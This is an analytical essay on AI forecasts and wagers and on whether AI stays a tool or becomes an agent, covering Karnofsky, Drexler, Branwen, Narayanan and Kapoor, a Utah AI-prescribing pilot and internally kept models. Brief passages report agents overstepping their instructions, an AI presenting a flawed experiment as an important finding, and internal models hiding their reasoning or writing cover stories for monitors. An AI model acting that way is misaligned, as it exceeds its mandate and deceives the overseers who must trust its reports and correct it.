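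In August 2026, three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet $60,000 that AI will bring explosive economic growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

| Forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
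| AI researchers, October 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | When will the first general AI system arrive? | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, November 2025 | Which scenario will 2030 most resemble? | 28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid |
| Growth bet, August 2026 | Will US real GDP per person rise at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033? | Odds that break even at 20% |

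Only the growth bet was made after the spring of 2026, so most of these numbers predate the results that would have surprised the forecasters most. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. A nine-year error on a famous, precisely stated problem is a good reason not to rely on the medians. But a proof can be checked perfectly, and forecasters may not have underestimated AI in the same way on work that can't be.

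*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors, describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at publication was 2028, later than in the scenario, which used the single year he thought most likely. By November 2025 his median had moved to about 2030. He and two colleagues, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, then moved their estimates earlier in an update for the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding as putting research a few months ahead of the original scenario. The estimates have moved by years in both directions within eighteen months, which suggests that no single one is very reliable.

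### The Marcus–Brundage wager

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a more concrete test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet, in which Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Several of the tasks come from a challenge in Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), but the new list leaves out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because neither Marcus nor Brundage wanted the result to depend on robots.

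A panel of judges will decide. The AI can't use ten completely separate systems, and each task should require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has bothered to do it. They haven't ruled on anything yet, so the right-hand column below is an assessment of whether the evidence meets the terms.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
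|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unproven; needs hours of video and a sense of humour |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | Probably within reach; a large context window holds a whole novel |
| Write short biographies and obituaries to *New York Times* standard, with no obvious inventions | Disputed; Marcus says that models still make things up |
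| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Close; models solve unfamiliar puzzle games, but fast-moving ones are harder |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Disputed; depends on how strictly judges treat rare inventions |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents write programs of this size, but not reliably without bugs |
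| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | No convincing example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No convincing example |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Matrix multiplication is a candidate; the Riemann proof had too much human help |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very close |

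AI has made the most progress on the proof-conversion task. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project in 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and that Claude then completed it in eleven days. The wager requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, so one example doesn't formally settle it, but it is hard to imagine a system that could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and not most ordinary papers.

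Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models score 60–90% on professional tests that include legal reasoning. Those scores predate the models of autumn 2026, and none of the tests requires a complete legal brief that would persuade a judge.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's 2025 prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus put the number solved so far at "approximately zero". That understated progress on the games and novels tasks even then, and the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has since made it untenable.

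Marcus is still likely to win. Brundage can miss only two tasks, and three of them call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. If AI produces neither the books nor the screenplay, it must do every other task, including the one involving jokes in films and the Nobel-level discovery. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. At ten to one, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair. Most office workers have never written anything of Pulitzer quality, so AI could fall short of the bet's terms and still be able to do their jobs.

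## Would people keep AI as a tool even if it could work alone?

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, and airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. An employer whose AI could do an accountant's whole job might likewise keep an accountant to approve its work. AI would then remain a tool by choice. People could also let AI act alone before it is reliable enough.

### Karnofsky's case for advice without action

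Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for AI that advises but doesn't act. In May 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about powerful AI with goals of its own, for neglecting this possibility. His main example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another or ignore it.

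*Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's critique, quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, such as a short journey. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so even a very advanced AI could be extraordinarily useful without acting by itself. He thought this should be the default picture of AGI.

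He was right that people can usually choose the second step, since the same language model can be a tool in a chat window or an agent in a harness that lets it act. But AI companies have gone beyond advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 to answer questions, and in 2026 it designed GPT-6 Astra to do the work inside other software. In Anthropic's promotional customer story *Working at the frontier*, Alberti of the coding company Cognition recalls telling Claude Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up, and finding eight hours later that it was still going and had made real progress.

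Karnofsky also assumed that people could judge the advice, and having the final say protects them only if they can check what they are approving. A driver soon notices a bad route, but someone reading the summary of a complicated plan may not notice that the plan is bad. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, has pointed out that the summary may leave out the drawback that would matter most to the reader. Epoch AI's staff faced a similar problem when Astra wrote up a flawed experiment as an important finding.

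### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, took the idea further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people could get everything advanced AI offers without building a single general agent. They could instead use a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge while another looks for faults in the design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task, including AI research. No part of it would need lasting goals, and people would choose between the services' competing proposals.

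Companies in 2026 use AI roughly like this. They give most agents an assignment and a budget, and often have one agent check another's work. But these agents mostly run on a few general models, which companies adapt to each task with instructions and a harness. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, has one model play five doctors. This makes the checking less valuable, because copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

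Agents given a limited task may still go beyond it. In 2026, agents repeatedly overstepped their instructions, and The Indian Express reports that a series of hacking incidents led Anthropic's chief executive to call for a voluntary slowdown across the industry.

### Why competition favours agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that people who use tools will lose out to people who use agents. One reason is speed. A trading program can't act faster than the person who has to approve each decision.

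As AI agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. If an agent writes a program in 20 minutes and an engineer spends an hour reviewing it, her review takes up 75% of the total. If next year's agent needs only two minutes, the same review takes up 97%, and her employer can save far more time by dropping it than by buying an even faster agent.

Human approval can also make results worse. Branwen gives the example of chess tournaments in which people play with the help of programs. At first, people added a lot by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

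Branwen's other argument is that agents are better at thinking, because they can choose what to look at and how long to spend on it. A doctor who can order tests will usually make a better diagnosis than one who gets a fixed file. And an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can learn not to act when acting doesn't help. Products have moved in this direction, and many assistants meant only to answer questions now search the web and run code before they reply.

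But this second argument justifies much less autonomy than the first. An AI can take forty actions of its own to research mortgages, and so get most of the benefit of choosing what to read, while still leaving the customer to sign the contract and control her money.

The argument about speed leaves out the cost of mistakes, although Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents. Suppose each change takes an hour to review, which costs $80 and catches every mistake. If a bad change to a website costs $400 to fix, reviewing every change saves money only if more than one in five is bad. For payroll, where a bad change might cost $40,000, the threshold falls to one in 500. So competition should remove people first from work where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo.

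That is roughly what has happened. Agents work longest without supervision in programming, where people can test and reverse an agent's changes. In commercial transactions, other companies can also refuse to deal with an agent, as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase have done.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout. They set out this view in a widely read 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan summarises in a talk of the same title. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. They divide the process into stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen.

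| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Building products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably | Studies of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Users have to learn, and some uses are risky | Surveys |
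| Adaptation | Products personalised to an extreme degree | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan's figures for AI show a similar gap between having a technology and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of those hours. Narayanan also argues that slow adoption slows invention. He thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to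 learn by doing, which it can do only where people let it, as with self-driving cars.

The second part of the argument is about power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. A more capable AI doesn't automatically have more power, because people and institutions decide what it may do. They expect a growing share of most jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They accept that people add almost nothing to a chess program, but think chess is unusual because speed of calculation matters so much. They argue that in many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already near that limit.

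People would stay in control only if owners and regulators kept insisting on supervision, even when it costs more than the AI does. Slow adoption wouldn't ensure this on its own, because an agent that spreads slowly can still work unsupervised.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AGI is not a milestone. The first atomic bomb was one, because its explosion was unmistakable and it soon affected the war. By contrast, they think no particular level of AI ability has special significance, and any economic effects would have to wait for products, training and reorganisation. So in their view, businesses and governments have no new reason to act when a company announces AGI.

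In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI. In the three months since, business use of AI in the United States has kept rising gradually. This is consistent with the claim above, but three months is too short to test a claim about decades.

### Is AI really like electricity?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to make their claims about AI's limits irrelevant. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up makes this objection harder to dismiss, but faster research won't make hospitals or courts change their rules any sooner.

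The objection is stronger if firms need to adapt less as AI improves. Electric motors showed their full value only in a new kind of factory, but an agent that could read email, join calls and use a firm's existing software could take over a clerk's work without the firm rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is weakest for such an agent, although nobody has built one that is reliable enough.

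*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 online essay, concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that adoption is slow because of how institutions work, so the pace is not evidence about the technology itself. *AI as Normal Technology* also claims that AI isn't, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. The 2026 essay objects that this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it.

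The essay warns that chess players made the same mistake. Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, was still arguing in 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. According to the essay, the person had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. The essay also disputes that people are near a natural limit in most other fields. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, attempts to predict protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

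Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about hand-written code has held up poorly. They wrote that AI products would still need a great deal of it, even as the models inside them became more general. According to the essay's reply, Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. If AI can also build the products it powers, the second stage in Narayanan's table should get faster.

The essay argues persuasively that the comparison with electricity may fail in the long run. But for a forecast that ends around 2030, slow institutions could be enough to keep AI a tool in most workplaces, whatever kind of technology it turns out to be.

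### What people gain from AI tools

Narayanan's four kinds of measurement give very different impressions of 2026. Benchmark scores rose fastest. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, by November Claude Fable 5.2 could complete 41.25% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to the required standard, more than double the best mid-year rate.

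People who work with AI have also gained from newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. The researchers randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The task suits AI unusually well because a timer shows at once whether a change has helped. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

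It has become hard to compare how programmers work with and without AI. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried again with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even on some of their tasks. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. The people who refused may well be the ones who gain most from AI, so the new data probably understate its benefit.

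In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this gain, including that some programmers misjudged their own speed in 2025.

Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of businesses used AI, and more than 60% did in computing and publishing.

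Profits have changed least. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. AI could still be saving time without raising profits, because competitors may use the same tools and cut their prices, or employees may spend the saved time on more careful work. The effect may also be growing at companies that had already reported one, which a yes-or-no answer can't show. Still, the share should have risen if many companies had found a way to have AI do whole jobs.

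*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that even if AI sets a new record for working autonomously, that won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control to it.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is giving AI control of one small medical decision in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses a treatment from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes groups such as pregnant women. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of supervision.

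| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out |
| All later patients | Spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

The software is a tool for the first 100 patients. From the 101st patient on, it acts first and the doctor checks afterwards, even if it has not improved at treating acne.

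A hundred reviews can't rule out rare mistakes. If the doctors found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The state also requires Nolla to report any harm within 24 hours and to track how often the doctors agree with the AI.

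The financial pressure to remove the doctor is strong, as Branwen would expect. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI policy office, also points to long waits and a shortage of medical workers. But John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own, and that he doesn't think it can meet the standards doctors must meet.

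Institutions objected mostly to how the state introduced the technology. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. When that programme began, the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its pilot started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

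The case partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a regulator decides what the AI may do and can revise that decision. But they expect such changes to take decades, whereas under Utah's plan a doctor approves prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. Each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no clinician writes it.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

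Some people at AI companies want to restrict who can use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

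Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user about how it reached its advice. If a model's explanation can't be trusted, people who read it before approving the model's plan have much less protection than they think.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

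A model that a company keeps for internal use can still be an agent. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people remained in control of AI research at Anthropic and mostly used the models as assistants, but it also saw signs that the models would soon contribute more on their own. If companies stop releasing their strongest models, one of them could be using a human-level agent internally while everyone else still uses weaker systems as tools.

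In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people in the debate oppose handing the future over to AI but have realised the pressure to do so will be very strong. He complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan."

As a compromise, companies could keep their strongest models in-house and sell access only through products for particular fields, such as business, science and mathematics. Customers would get something like Drexler's bounded services, but only the developer could make full use of the general model behind them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that even testing and using such models internally carries risks.
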